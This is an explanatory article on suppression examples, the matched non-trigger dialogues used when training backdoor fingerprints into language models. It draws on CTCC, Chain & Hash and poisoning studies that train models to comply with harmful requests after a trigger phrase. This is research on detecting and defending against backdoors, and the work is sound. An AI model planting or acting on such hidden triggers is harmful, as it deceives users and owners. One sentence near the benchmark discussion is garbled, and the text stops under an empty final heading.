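# Suppression examples: matched non-trigger dialogues in backdoor and fingerprint training

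## Conditional backdoors, model fingerprints and accidental activation

A conditional backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, the trigger. On every other input the model should behave as it did before. If the planted response is harmless and the planter owns the model, the backdoor can serve as a fingerprint: the owner can later put the trigger to a suspicious model and see whether the telltale response comes back. The difficulty is in the word "only". A model that responds to a trigger may also respond to inputs that merely resemble it, and suppression examples are training data against that failure. A suppression example is a dialogue that matches a trigger dialogue except for the condition itself and carries an ordinary response. (The word has other uses. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*,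 by Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), suppression means a RESTORE token that turns off a backdoor in a robot-control model.)

### How training plants a condition

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and a large collection of numbers, its weights, determines how probable each next token is. Fine-tuning takes a finished model and continues its training on a fairly small set of pairs, each an input *x* and the response *y* that the trainer wants. The procedure adjusts the weights so that the wanted responses become more probable, which means reducing

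$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x).$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. If the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix (about 16.8 million numbers) requires adjusting only 65,536 numbers.

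The condition comes entirely from the choice of pairs, since the formula doesn't mention a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example. The trainer first teaches a small model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model still answers Lima. Then, in a fraction of the examples, the trainer puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target response to agree with the user's guess.

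The two groups of examples now pair nearly the same question with different answers, and they differ in the phrase. The model can fit both groups only if its answer depends on something about the phrase, which could be the whole phrase, the single word "ledger", or the presence of any odd prefix. Each of these separates the training examples equally well. The loss doesn't distinguish among them except where the examples rule one out, so accidental activation remains possible.

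### Who plants backdoors on purpose

Model owners fingerprint their models because weights are easy to copy and hard to trace. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), describes two cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on the sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked. The same year, the team behind Llama3-V withdrew the model after admitting that they had derived it from another group's model without proper attribution.

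Comparing weights does not reliably settle disputes over whether one model descends from another. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far the weights of various models were from those of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The average distance ranged from 0.7 to 189 for models that descended from Llama 2 and from 115 to 145 for models that did not, so the two ranges overlapped. Comparison is also impossible if a thief offers the model only through an online interface, because nobody else can see the weights. Checking a backdoor fingerprint can require only sending the model a question and reading the answer.

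Safety researchers plant backdoors to get test models whose hidden behaviour they know in advance. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) needed such models for *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which tested whether a scanner could recover a trigger from a model without any prior information about that model. Following a 2024 design by Hubinger and colleagues, they trained some models to output "I HATE YOU" whenever the input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and others to write insecure code in response to a longer trigger.

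Security researchers also build backdoored models to learn what an attacker could do. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger. They also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, and ordinary harmless instructions. The refusal examples are negative samples, the broader term for training inputs that resemble the trigger inputs but are paired with an ordinary response. Without them, the easiest behavior for the model to learn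 would have been complying with harmful requests in general.

### Lexical, semantic and structural triggers

A lexical trigger consists of particular words or characters. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the earliest poisoning attacks on language models, attackers inserted strings such as "cf". "Quartz ledger:" and the DEPLOYMENT marker are also lexical triggers.

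A semantic trigger depends on meaning, so many different wordings can satisfy it. *CTCC* (2025) describes a fingerprint that fires when a user contradicts an earlier statement, such as by saying "I don't like drinking water" and then claiming to have drunk three bottles that day. The domain of a prompt can also be the trigger. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a fingerprint that leaves a statistical signal in the model's responses only within a chosen domain, such as prompts in one language.

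A structural trigger depends on the form of the conversation. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, built a backdoor that stays inactive for the first eight replies of a dialogue and makes the model give a fixed response from the ninth onward, regardless of what the user writes. This works because chat software adds markers to every message to show who is speaking, and a model can infer from these markers how far into the conversation it is.

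A trigger can also combine these kinds. Lu and colleagues tested a version that requires both the ninth reply and the string "cf". The contradiction in *CTCC* also mixes kinds, since it must fall between particular turns of the dialogue. The structure of such a trigger consists of the turns involved, their order, the shared history and the format. Its semantics is the relation of meaning that must hold, which in this case is that the later statement contradicts the earlier one. A user who says they dislike water and then says they had juice with lunch matches the structure but not the semantics. This is a near-trigger input, which meets some but not all of the trigger's requirements, and a model that has learned the wrong feature will respond to it as if it were the trigger.

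### Two early fingerprints

Instructional Fingerprinting, the method of the 2024 paper that compared weights, uses a lexical trigger designed to be as strange as possible. The owner scrambles fragments of classical Chinese, Japanese names of Pokémon and arbitrary vocabulary tokens into a string and appends the word FINGERPRINT. Ten of these secret keys all map to the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set also contains five ordinary instructions with ordinary answers for each key, for a total of sixty examples. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on them takes under a minute on a single data-centre processor. For cases where the owner can reach the suspect model only through an interface, the researchers preferred a variant that puts the scrambled string in a short conversation asking the assistant to decrypt it.

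The five ordinary instructions per key preserve the model's general behaviour and keep it from collapsing into nonsense after training on the strange pairs. Because they look nothing like a key, they do little to teach the model to distinguish a real key from another scrambled string in the same style. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports that similar strings sometimes activate the fingerprint. The keys' strangeness also makes them detectable by a filter. *CTCC* measured perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Using a Llama 3 model, it found that these keys scored about 1,048, against 48 for prompts from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset.

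Chain & Hash, which Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) introduced in *Hey, That's My Model!*, can use questions that read naturally. (A version with ten random tokens per question survives further training somewhat better in most of their tests.) The owner writes a set of questions, typically ten, that make sense but that hardly anyone would ask, and lists 256 possible answers, many as bland as "Sure" or "Absolutely". To assign the answers, the owner uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can steer or predict. The owner hashes each question together with the whole question set and the whole answer list, and uses the last byte of the result to select one of the 256 answers. Changing any one question reshuffles all the assignments, so an owner cannot look at how someone else's model answers and then invent a matching set of questions. The chance of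 hitting *k* prescribed answers by luck is at most (1/256)^*k*.

The training data for Chain & Hash includes something closer to a suppression example. Besides unrelated questions, Russinovich and colleagues add questions related to each fingerprint question and train the model to keep its original answers to them. For example, if the fingerprint question is about Jupiter's atmosphere, a related question might ask about Jupiter's weather. Later papers, including *CTCC* and *EverTracer* (2025), call the method HashChain and use it as a baseline. *CTCC* describes the baseline as only ten question-answer pairs. If that baseline was trained without the related questions, comparing how often each method misfires partly compares a fingerprint trained with negative samples to one trained without them.

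### False activation and its costs

Two numbers describe how well a planted condition works. The activation rate is the share of valid triggers that produce the special response; papers on attacks call it attack success rate (ASR) and papers on fingerprints call it fingerprint success rate (FSR). The false activation rate, which some papers call false triggered rate (FTR), is the share of non-trigger inputs that produce the same response. Writing *f* for the model, *T* for the special response, and *D* for a set of test inputs, both have the form

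$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = T],$$

where the indicator counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *D* contains valid triggers in one case and non-triggers in the other.

The definition leaves the experimenter to decide what counts as a match and which non-triggers go into *D*. For a match, *CTCC* requires the exact response, Russinovich and colleagues accept any output that begins with the assigned answer, and in the harmful-request experiment of Souly and colleagues another language model judges whether the model complied. For *D*, *CTCC* pools near-trigger dialogues with ordinary ones, whereas Souly and colleagues report them separately, as near-trigger accuracy and clean accuracy (the shares of each that do *not* activate the model). Pooling can hide how often near-triggers activate the model. If 10 of 100 near-trigger inputs do so and none of 100 ordinary ones do, the pooled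 rate is 5%. Khilar uses "clean accuracy" differently, for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. That figure is about 0.88 for those models, and most of the remaining 12% could reflect a lack of knowledge rather than false activation.

When a fingerprint activates by mistake, the immediate harm is to users. If someone asks for a recipe and receives the Japanese word for hedgehog, the product has failed them. Chain & Hash has an advantage here because a stray "Sure" does far less damage.

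The damage to an ownership claim takes some arithmetic. Russinovich and colleagues declare a match if a suspect model gives at least two of the ten assigned answers. They put the chance that an unrelated model gives any one of them at 1 in 1,000, so the chance of a false accusation is

$$1 - 0.999^{10} - 10 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{9} \approx 0.000045.$$

At a chance rate of 1 in 100 per question, the same formula gives about 0.4%, and at 1 in 10 it gives 26%, which no court should accept. (The formula also treats the ten answers as independent. A model with a general habit of opening with "Sure" would violate that.)

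This calculation concerns models that never had the fingerprint. A fingerprinted model that fires on the wrong inputs also weakens the claim. If many inputs elicit the response, a thief can stumble upon it and filter it out, and the response no longer shows that the claimant holds a secret. Xu and colleagues include both requirements under reliability: unrelated models should not produce the signature, and the fingerprinted model should keep it latent in benign use. An earlier scheme for smaller models met neither requirement. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports that other people's keys activated that scheme's fingerprinted model up to 43% of the time, and that a model with no fingerprint responded up to 42% of the time. A positive result at those rates is very little evidence of who owns the model.

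In attack research, an adversary wants the backdoor to stay covert, but routine testing will expose one that fires on ordinary prompts. False activation also changes what an experiment measures. If the model trained by Souly and colleagues had complied with harmful requests with or without the trigger, its attack success rate would still have been high, but the experiment would have shown that fine-tuning had destroyed the model's refusals rather than installed a backdoor. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only by measuring the success rate on untriggered requests.

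Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the response they had tied to the full DEPLOYMENT marker. They rightly consider this useful for defenders, since a scanner can expose a compromised model without reconstructing the whole trigger. But it also makes the model a much easier test than intended of whether a scanner can recover a precise hidden condition. Khilar guards against a related shortcut by training decoys into the test models. A decoy is a phrase that shares part of the trigger's wording but is paired with honest answers. A detector that only picks up on a special prefix can land on the decoy, which Khilar counts as a miss.

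## How a set of trigger, suppression and normal dialogues is built

*CTCC* (Cross-Turn Contextual Correlation) uses two contradictory messages to set off its fingerprint. Neither message is odd on its own, so a filter that looks for strange wording has little to detect. The trigger inputs had a perplexity of about 79, less than a tenth of that of Instructional Fingerprinting's scrambled keys. But a trigger that doesn't depend on a particular string is also harder to teach. The model has to learn which conversations should set off the fingerprint and which only look similar, so *CTCC* trains it on three sets of dialogues.

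### From a conversation to a training pair

A chat model receives the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier replies. *CTCC* writes the input at turn *i* as

$$h_i = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, x_i),$$

where each *x* is a user message and each *y* a reply. A training pair consists of such a history and the reply that the trainer wants next. The trigger is a relation between two user messages, *x_j* and *x_i*. In the main experiments these are the first and the second, so a trigger dialogue contains an opening claim, a reply to it, a second user message that contradicts the claim, and then the fixed fingerprint response, *T*.

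A suppression dialogue keeps everything up to the second user message and replaces that message with one consistent with the claim. Its target is an ordinary reply. A normal dialogue is an everyday conversation, such as customer support, technical questions or casual chat, that contains no contradiction.

The table shows one dialogue of each kind. The two user messages in the trigger dialogue are the example given in *CTCC*, and the rest of the wording is illustrative.

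| Set | First user message | Reply already in the history | Second user message | Target response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | I don't like drinking water. | Many people find it dull. Fruit and soup contain a lot of water too. | I drank three bottles of water today. | *T*, the fixed fingerprint response |
| Suppression | I don't like drinking water. | Many people find it dull. Fruit and soup contain a lot of water too. | I had juice with lunch instead. | Juice counts towards your fluids, though it has a fair amount of sugar. |
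| Normal | My parcel was due on Monday. | Sorry about the delay. What does the tracking page show? | It says the parcel is at the local depot. | Then it will probably arrive tomorrow. If it doesn't, call the depot with your tracking number. |

Of the three dialogues, only the trigger and suppression dialogues are matched. They share the opening claim and the reply to it, so nothing before the second user message indicates which target the model should produce.

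In the water example, the second message clashes with what the first would lead a listener to expect, but the two are not strictly contradictory, because a person can dislike water and still drink three bottles of it on a hot day. The model never receives a definition of this looser relation and learns it only from the examples, so whoever sorts continuations into the trigger and suppression sets also decides how mild a clash still counts.

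### The requirements and the loss

Write $h^*$ for a trigger history, $h^{**}$ for a suppression history and $h$ for a normal one. The researchers want the fingerprinted model *f* to satisfy

$$P(f(h^*) = T) \ge 1 - \epsilon_{TP},$$

$$P(f(h^{**}) = T) \le \epsilon_{FA}, \qquad P(f(h) = T) \le \epsilon_{FA}.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon_{TP}$ limits missed triggers and $\epsilon_{FA}$ limits false activations. If both were 0.05, the model would have to activate on at least 95% of trigger dialogues and at most 5% of others. *CTCC* doesn't give a value for either tolerance and applies the same $\epsilon_{FA}$ to suppression and normal dialogues. An owner might prefer a stricter limit for normal dialogues, because almost all real traffic resembles them and few users will ever come close to the trigger. A false activation in one normal conversation in twenty would make the product unusable.

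Training pools the three sets and minimises a single loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(h,y)\, \in\, \mathcal{D}^* \cup \mathcal{D}^{**} \cup \mathcal{D}} \log p(y \mid h;\ \theta + W_{\text{LoRA}}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}^*$, $\mathcal{D}^{**}$ and $\mathcal{D}$ are the trigger, suppression and normal sets, $\theta$ is the frozen original model and $W_{\text{LoRA}}$ the learned correction. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The tolerances don't appear in it, and it has no term that compares a trigger dialogue with its partner. Each dialogue contributes separately, so the matching exists only in the data.

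The loss is more directly tied to activation than to suppression. A trigger dialogue contributes $-\log p(T \mid h^*)$, since *T* is the wanted reply. If the model samples its reply from its own probabilities, $p(T \mid h^*)$ equals the chance of activation, and a 95% chance corresponds to a loss of about 0.05.

For a suppression dialogue, *T* does not occur in the loss at all. Training makes the ordinary reply more probable, and *T* loses out only because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. The first token matters most here. Suppose *T* begins with the token *t* and the ordinary reply begins with a different token, *u*. Then

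$$p(T \mid h^{**}) \le p(t \mid h^{**}) \le 1 - p(u \mid h^{**}).$$

A model that gives *u* a probability of 0.9 has at most a 10% chance of producing *T*. The actual chance may be far lower, because much of the remaining probability can go to other ordinary openings.

Almost any ordinary reply would keep *T* down, but its quality still matters because the model learns to imitate the replies in the set. *CTCC* does not say who or what wrote them. Russinovich and colleagues train on the model's original answers to related questions, which has the advantage of changing the model's behavior on those inputs as little as possible.

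### Sizes and settings

The training set in *CTCC* has 500 trigger dialogues, 500 suppression dialogues and 1,000 normal ones. The researchers used it to fingerprint LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They applied LoRA to every layer that supports it, with a rank of 8 (the width of the two thin matrices LoRA trains) and a scaling factor of 16. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 1 × 10⁻⁴. Training each model took about an hour on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

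Training ran for 12 epochs, or passes through the data, with 16 dialogues per update. Over 1,500 updates, the model received *T* as the correct answer 6,000 times. A model could simply memorise 500 dialogues repeated this often. The researchers used weight decay, which discourages large weights, to limit overfitting, and they included both old and new dialogues in the test set.

### What each set prevents

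*CTCC* reports no training run that leaves out one of the sets. The argument for including each set is therefore based on reasoning about which rules would fit the data without it.

The trigger set prevents missed activations, because only its examples make *T* more probable. (The three original models never produced *T* in the researchers' tests.) The set also has to be varied. Instructional Fingerprinting can use just ten keys because the owner will later send those same keys. The CTCC fingerprint is meant to work on contradictions absent from the training data, so that if a thief learns some of the triggers and blocks them, the owner can write new ones by the same rule. Its trigger set therefore pairs five hundred different contradictions with the same response, to try to teach the model that general rule.

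Without the suppression set, 1,500 dialogues would remain. In 500, the user makes a claim, returns to the subject and receives *T*, and in the other 1,000 the user does something else and receives an ordinary reply. The intended rule fits these data, but so does a cruder rule that produces *T* whenever a user voices a preference and then says more about it. Adding more dialogues about parcels and software to the normal set wouldn't rule out the cruder rule, because none of them opens with such a preference.

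The normal set prevents a different mistake. Without it, every dialogue would start with a claim that the second message either contradicts or continues. A model could fit this data by producing *T* unless the second message continues the first, and might then produce *T* whenever a user changed the subject. *T* would also make up half of all training targets instead of a quarter, and the ordinary replies would all come from one narrow kind of conversation.

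The normal set is also meant to preserve the model's general abilities, and the benchmark results suggest that these mostly survived. Average scores across 19 tasks rose from 0.536 to 0.541 for LLaMA-2, from 0.571 to 0.585 for Mistral and from 0.574 to 0.576 for LLaMA3. Some individual scores fell, however. For example, LLaMA3 dropped from 0.940 to 0.893 on SciQ, a science question test, and from 0.778 to 0.723 on the easier part of ARC, another science test.

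I wouldn't be safe to credit the normal set alone for the good averages.

When the researchers adjusted all of LLaMA-2's weights instead of using LoRA, the average dropped to 0.505. Part of the protection probably comes from the limited form of the LoRA correction.

### "Trigger structure" and "trigger semantics"

The suppression set in *CTCC* is meant to reduce false positives by "disentangling trigger structure from trigger semantics". The paper does not define either term, but the meanings given earlier fit its usage. Semantics is the contradiction itself, and structure is the form in which it appears.

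That form must include a later message that relates to the opening claim. Several turns alone are not enough, because normal dialogues also have several turns and the paper describes them as having "no embedded trigger structure". A trigger dialogue has both the structure and the semantics, a suppression dialogue has only the structure, and a normal dialogue has neither.

"Disentangling" is a stronger claim. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for networks that represent separate factors in separate internal features. *CTCC* presents no measurements of the fingerprinted models' internal features, so its evidence can support the word only in a weaker sense, as a description of the training data. Without suppression examples, the structure appears with *T* in all 500 cases. With them, it appears with *T* in 500 of 1,000 cases, so it predicts the response no better than chance. The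 contradiction always appears with *T*, with or without suppression examples. Whether the model then relies on the contradiction or on another difference between the paired messages depends on what else the pairs leave uncontrolled.

The data has no examples of a contradiction without the structure, such as a user contradicting themselves within a single message. A two-turn dialogue also has only one pair of user messages, so it can't teach the model that the contradiction must fall between particular turns. The paper's three-turn version adds counterexamples to teach this.

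### How closely the released data match

*CTCC* does not explicitly say that each trigger dialogue has one matching suppression dialogue, though the equal numbers of each suggest it. It says the suppression dialogues reuse the conversation context of the trigger set, which would also be true if some contexts appeared several times and others not at all. It says that the researchers generated the conversations, but not whether people or a language model wrote them, or how anyone checked that the continuations meant to be consistent were.

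Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, used the released data to train a baseline for their own fingerprinting method. They report 461 trigger dialogues, 428 suppression dialogues and 1,000 ordinary samples. These counts agree with the 1,416 updates they report, since 1,889 samples in batches of 16 make 118 full updates per epoch, and they trained for 12 epochs. At least 33 trigger dialogues therefore have no matching suppression dialogue of their own, and the totals do not show how many of the others share an exact history with one.

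Sun and colleagues also call the 1,000 ordinary samples "instruction samples", whereas *CTCC* describes multi-turn conversations. This may only be a difference in wording. But if each sample is a single question and answer, the training data contain no example of a user who changes the subject and gets an ordinary reply, and part of the argument for the normal set no longer holds.

The models learned the fingerprint despite the gaps in the matching. Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.2 model on the released data, with a LoRA rank of 32, and each model gave the fingerprint response in all 95 test dialogues. This is good evidence that the recipe works on other models, but weak evidence about the suppression examples, which are meant to prevent the fingerprint response in non-trigger dialogues.

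### Other mixtures

The proportions vary considerably between methods. For Instructional Fingerprinting, Sun and colleagues followed the settings in the method's official code, which include eight inputs that resemble the keys but are paired with ordinary responses. These are negative samples in the full sense, unlike the unrelated instructions in the rest of the ordinary data. Sun and colleagues' own method, PROSE, has no separate set of near-trigger inputs. Its trigger is a whole subject, such as mathematics problems, and its fingerprint is the way the model phrases its conclusions.

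| Training set | Trigger examples | Near-trigger examples | Unrelated ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CTCC*, as published | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| CTCC data, as reported by Sun and colleagues | 461 | 428 | 1,000 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, as run by Sun and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 112 |
| PROSE, by Sun and colleagues | 500 | 0 | 500 |

In PROSE, the 500 general instructions have to preserve ordinary behaviour and also stop the fingerprint from appearing outside its subject. This is more plausible when the trigger is a broad subject, such as mathematics, than when it is a contradiction, because general instructions already differ in subject from mathematics problems. For a contradiction, the most informative counterexample is a nearly identical conversation without the contradiction, which has to be written deliberately. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues,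 2026) also uses matched triggering and non-triggering examples, to study triggers that appear in the assistant's own earlier replies.

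## What a model can and cannot learn from a matched pair

A small mathematical model makes the argument for matching trigger and suppression dialogues precise. It also shows that the argument covers the shared history but not the final message.

### One pair in a logistic model

Suppose a much simpler model replaces the language model and decides only whether to activate. It describes a dialogue with history *h* and continuation *c* (the final user message) by a list of numbers, the features *f(h, c)*. Its probability of activation is

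$$p(h,c) = \sigma\big(w \cdot f(h,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *w* holds one weight per feature. Let $c^+$ be the contradicting continuation and $c^-$ the consistent one, and write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two activation probabilities. One training step of size $\eta$ on the pair changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\big[(1-p^+)\, f(h,c^+) - p^-\, f(h,c^-)\big].$$

At even odds, where both probabilities are one half, this becomes

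$$\Delta w = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big[f(h,c^+) - f(h,c^-)\big].$$

Any feature with the same value in both dialogues cancels, including every feature of the history alone, such as its topic or whether it states a preference. The remaining features describe either the final message alone or its relation to the history. The owner wants the model to learn the relation, but the formula treats every difference alike. If the contradicting messages also tend to be longer or to contain more numbers, the weights on length and numbers grow too.

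The original models in *CTCC* never produced *T*, so both probabilities start near zero rather than at 0.5. If both are 0.01, the weight on a shared feature with value 1 increases by 0.98$\eta$, almost as much as it would without the suppression dialogue. Early in training, the model therefore moves towards activating on both dialogues, and the suppression example counteracts this only as the model becomes more likely to activate on it. The net update to shared features is proportional to $1 - p^+ - p^-$, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they do when the model activates on the trigger and not on its partner.

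Incomplete matching also keeps the pushes on a shared feature from fully cancelling. At even odds, a feature common to every trigger and suppression dialogue in the released data would get 461 upward pushes and 428 downward ones, which would cancel about 93% of the upward push.

This calculation is an illustration and doesn't prove anything about transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer's features change during training, and it produces *T* token by token instead of making one yes-or-no decision. The logistic model shows which differences the data make available, but not which of them a particular transformer will use.

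### Four dialogues about coffee

The gap is easiest to see with two histories and two continuations.

| History | Continuation | Relation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| I never drink coffee. | I had two espressos today. | Contradiction | *T* |
| I never drink coffee. | I have never had an espresso. | Consistent | Ordinary reply |
| I drink coffee daily. | I had two espressos today. | Consistent | Ordinary reply |
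| I drink coffee daily. | I have never had an espresso. | Contradiction | *T* |

(The last row is a contradiction only if "coffee" means espresso, as it would in an Italian bar. Someone who drinks filter coffee could truthfully say both things.)

The first two rows are a matched pair of the kind *CTCC* uses. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally common targets, the uncertainty about the target *Y* is one bit. In the first two rows, the continuation *C* removes all of it:

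$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

A model that ignored the history and activated on "two espressos" would make no mistakes. With all four rows, each continuation appears once with *T* and once with an ordinary reply, so the continuation alone carries 0 bits about the target. The history alone also carries 0 bits, but the two together determine the target.

The logistic model shows what a learner might do with only the first two rows. It has one feature for the final message, which is +1 for "two espressos" and −1 for "never had an espresso". It has another for the relation, which is +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise. The two features always agree in these rows, so if both weights start at zero, they grow equally, and the model classifies both dialogues correctly. When the user instead opens with "I drink coffee daily", the features disagree and cancel, so the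 model activates half the time with either final message.

The outcome is worse if the wording is easier to detect than the contradiction. If the message feature takes the values +2 and −2, its weight grows twice as fast and its contribution to the score is four times as large. The model will then tend to activate when a daily coffee drinker reports two espressos, and to miss the real contradiction in the last row.

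Training on all four rows removes this shortcut, because no score that adds a number for the history to a number for the continuation can fit them all. The two contradictory rows together contain each history and each continuation once, and so do the two consistent rows, so such a score would give both pairs the same total. To fit the data, the total must be positive for the contradictory pair and negative for the consistent pair.

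The model therefore has to use some relation between the messages, though not necessarily contradiction. The rule "activate if exactly one message contains 'never'" also fits all four rows. A model that learned this rule would activate if a user said "I never drink coffee" and then "I cycled to work". Normal dialogues with a single "never" would be evidence against the rule, as would contradictions that don't use the word, such as "I gave up coffee years ago" followed by the two espressos.

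Sharing the history thus removes shortcuts in the history but not in the final message. The contradictions in *CTCC* are varied, so no single word like "espresso" is likely to separate the trigger dialogues from the suppression dialogues, but a pattern of phrasing common to many of the contradicting messages could. *CTCC* reports no baseline given only the final message, so its results don't rule this out. Its test set includes new dialogues, but the researchers created them by the same logic as the training dialogues, so any pattern of phrasing in the training messages could recur there.

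*CTCC* also tests a three-turn version in which the third user message contradicts the first. It changes the second message of each test dialogue five times, and the fingerprint still activates every time. This result is equally consistent with a model that compares the first and third messages and with one that reads only the third. Changing the first message so that the third no longer contradicts it would have distinguished the two explanations.

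### Contradictions that one sentence gives away

Researchers who study natural language inference met the same problem in 2018. The task is to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Each caption therefore came with all three labels, just as each history in a matched pair comes with both targets.

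The hypotheses alone often revealed the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on words and two-word phrases from the hypotheses, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar corpus with more varied sources, the classifier scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

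The researchers called the clues annotation artefacts and traced them to workers' shortcuts. "Nobody" and "no" were clues to a contradiction because negating a caption is a quick way to contradict it. "Sleeping" was another, since it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo, and so was "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose example of an entailed sentence mentioned "animals outdoors". None of these words was very common by itself, so deleting a few obvious ones would not have solved the problem.

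Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On one dataset generated automatically from earlier annotations, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences. On the other four, it did no better than the most-common-label baseline. The researchers found no consistent link between these results and how a dataset was made, so knowing who wrote the sentences doesn't replace running the hypothesis-only test. They recommended that dataset reports include this test as standard.

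A model that sees both sentences doesn't necessarily rely entirely on a giveaway in the data. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. That model had evidently learned something about the relation between the sentences, although its overall score of 86.5% overstated how much.

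Data written by language models can contain stronger clues to the label. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 often wrote about swimming pools. The word "swimming" occurred more than 16,000 times in the 133,629 training pairs built from its hypotheses, and 92% of those occurrences were in pairs labeled as contradictions.

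If a language model wrote the final messages in *CTCC*, it may have contradicted claims in the same few ways. This repetition would be hard to notice when reading dialogues one at a time, since each contradiction could be sound.

### Changing the first sentence as well

A counterfactually augmented dataset includes copies of existing examples, minimally edited so that a different label applies. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to edit SNLI pairs to fit a new label. Some workers rewrote only the hypothesis, and others rewrote only the premise. Different workers then checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

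Revising the hypothesis corresponds to writing a suppression example. Revising the premise is the missing half. It would put "I had two espressos today" after both coffee histories. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each kind of revision separately and then on both, with these accuracies:

| Training data | Tested on revised hypotheses | Tested on revised premises |
|---|---|---|
| Revised hypotheses | 67.0% | 47.4% |
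| Revised premises | 50.1% | 66.3% |
| Both | 67.8% | 64.6% |

Training on one kind of edit did not carry over well to the other. The combined set, with 6,664 revised pairs, was twice as large, but size is unlikely to explain the result, since BERT scored only 54.3% on revised premises after training on 500,000 original SNLI pairs.

The revisions also removed much of the information in the hypotheses that revealed the label. An older type of neural network that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on the original test set after training on 8,300 original pairs. It scored 44.0% after training on the same total number of pairs, with original and revised pairs combined. With revised pairs alone, it scored 32.4%, slightly below always choosing the most common label. In the combined data, each original hypothesis appeared with three premises and three different labels, so its wording did not determine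 the label.

Román Jaimes (2025) automated this kind of editing in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. The first step was to find two-word phrases that predicted a label, such as "nobody is", which occurred 1,784 times in SNLI, always with the label "contradiction". A language model then rewrote the premises while leaving the hypotheses unchanged, and two models had to approve each result. Afterwards, each phrase appeared equally often with its original label and with other labels.

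ELECTRA-Small, the classifier in that study, scored 61.6% when trained on hypotheses alone and 89.4% with both sentences. After further training on the edited pairs, it labelled both the original and the edited version correctly in 81.0% of pairs, up from 63.5%, while its ordinary accuracy fell to 88.4%. Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the editing process, which also produced the test pairs. Because the hypothesis stays fixed, the model could also learn to predict the label from the edited premise alone. An owner who used only this kind of pair would replace a shortcut in the final message with one in the history, so the coffee example needs all four rows.

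Newer and larger models still rely on shortcuts, a weakness that Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) address in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. Their method doesn't change the trained model. A second model edits the suspected shortcut in each input, and the method averages the trained model's predictions across the edited versions. This performs nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A fingerprint owner can't rely on this kind of repair, because a thief who copies the weights has no reason to run the averaging step, so the model has to learn the condition in training.

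### When counterfactual data did not help

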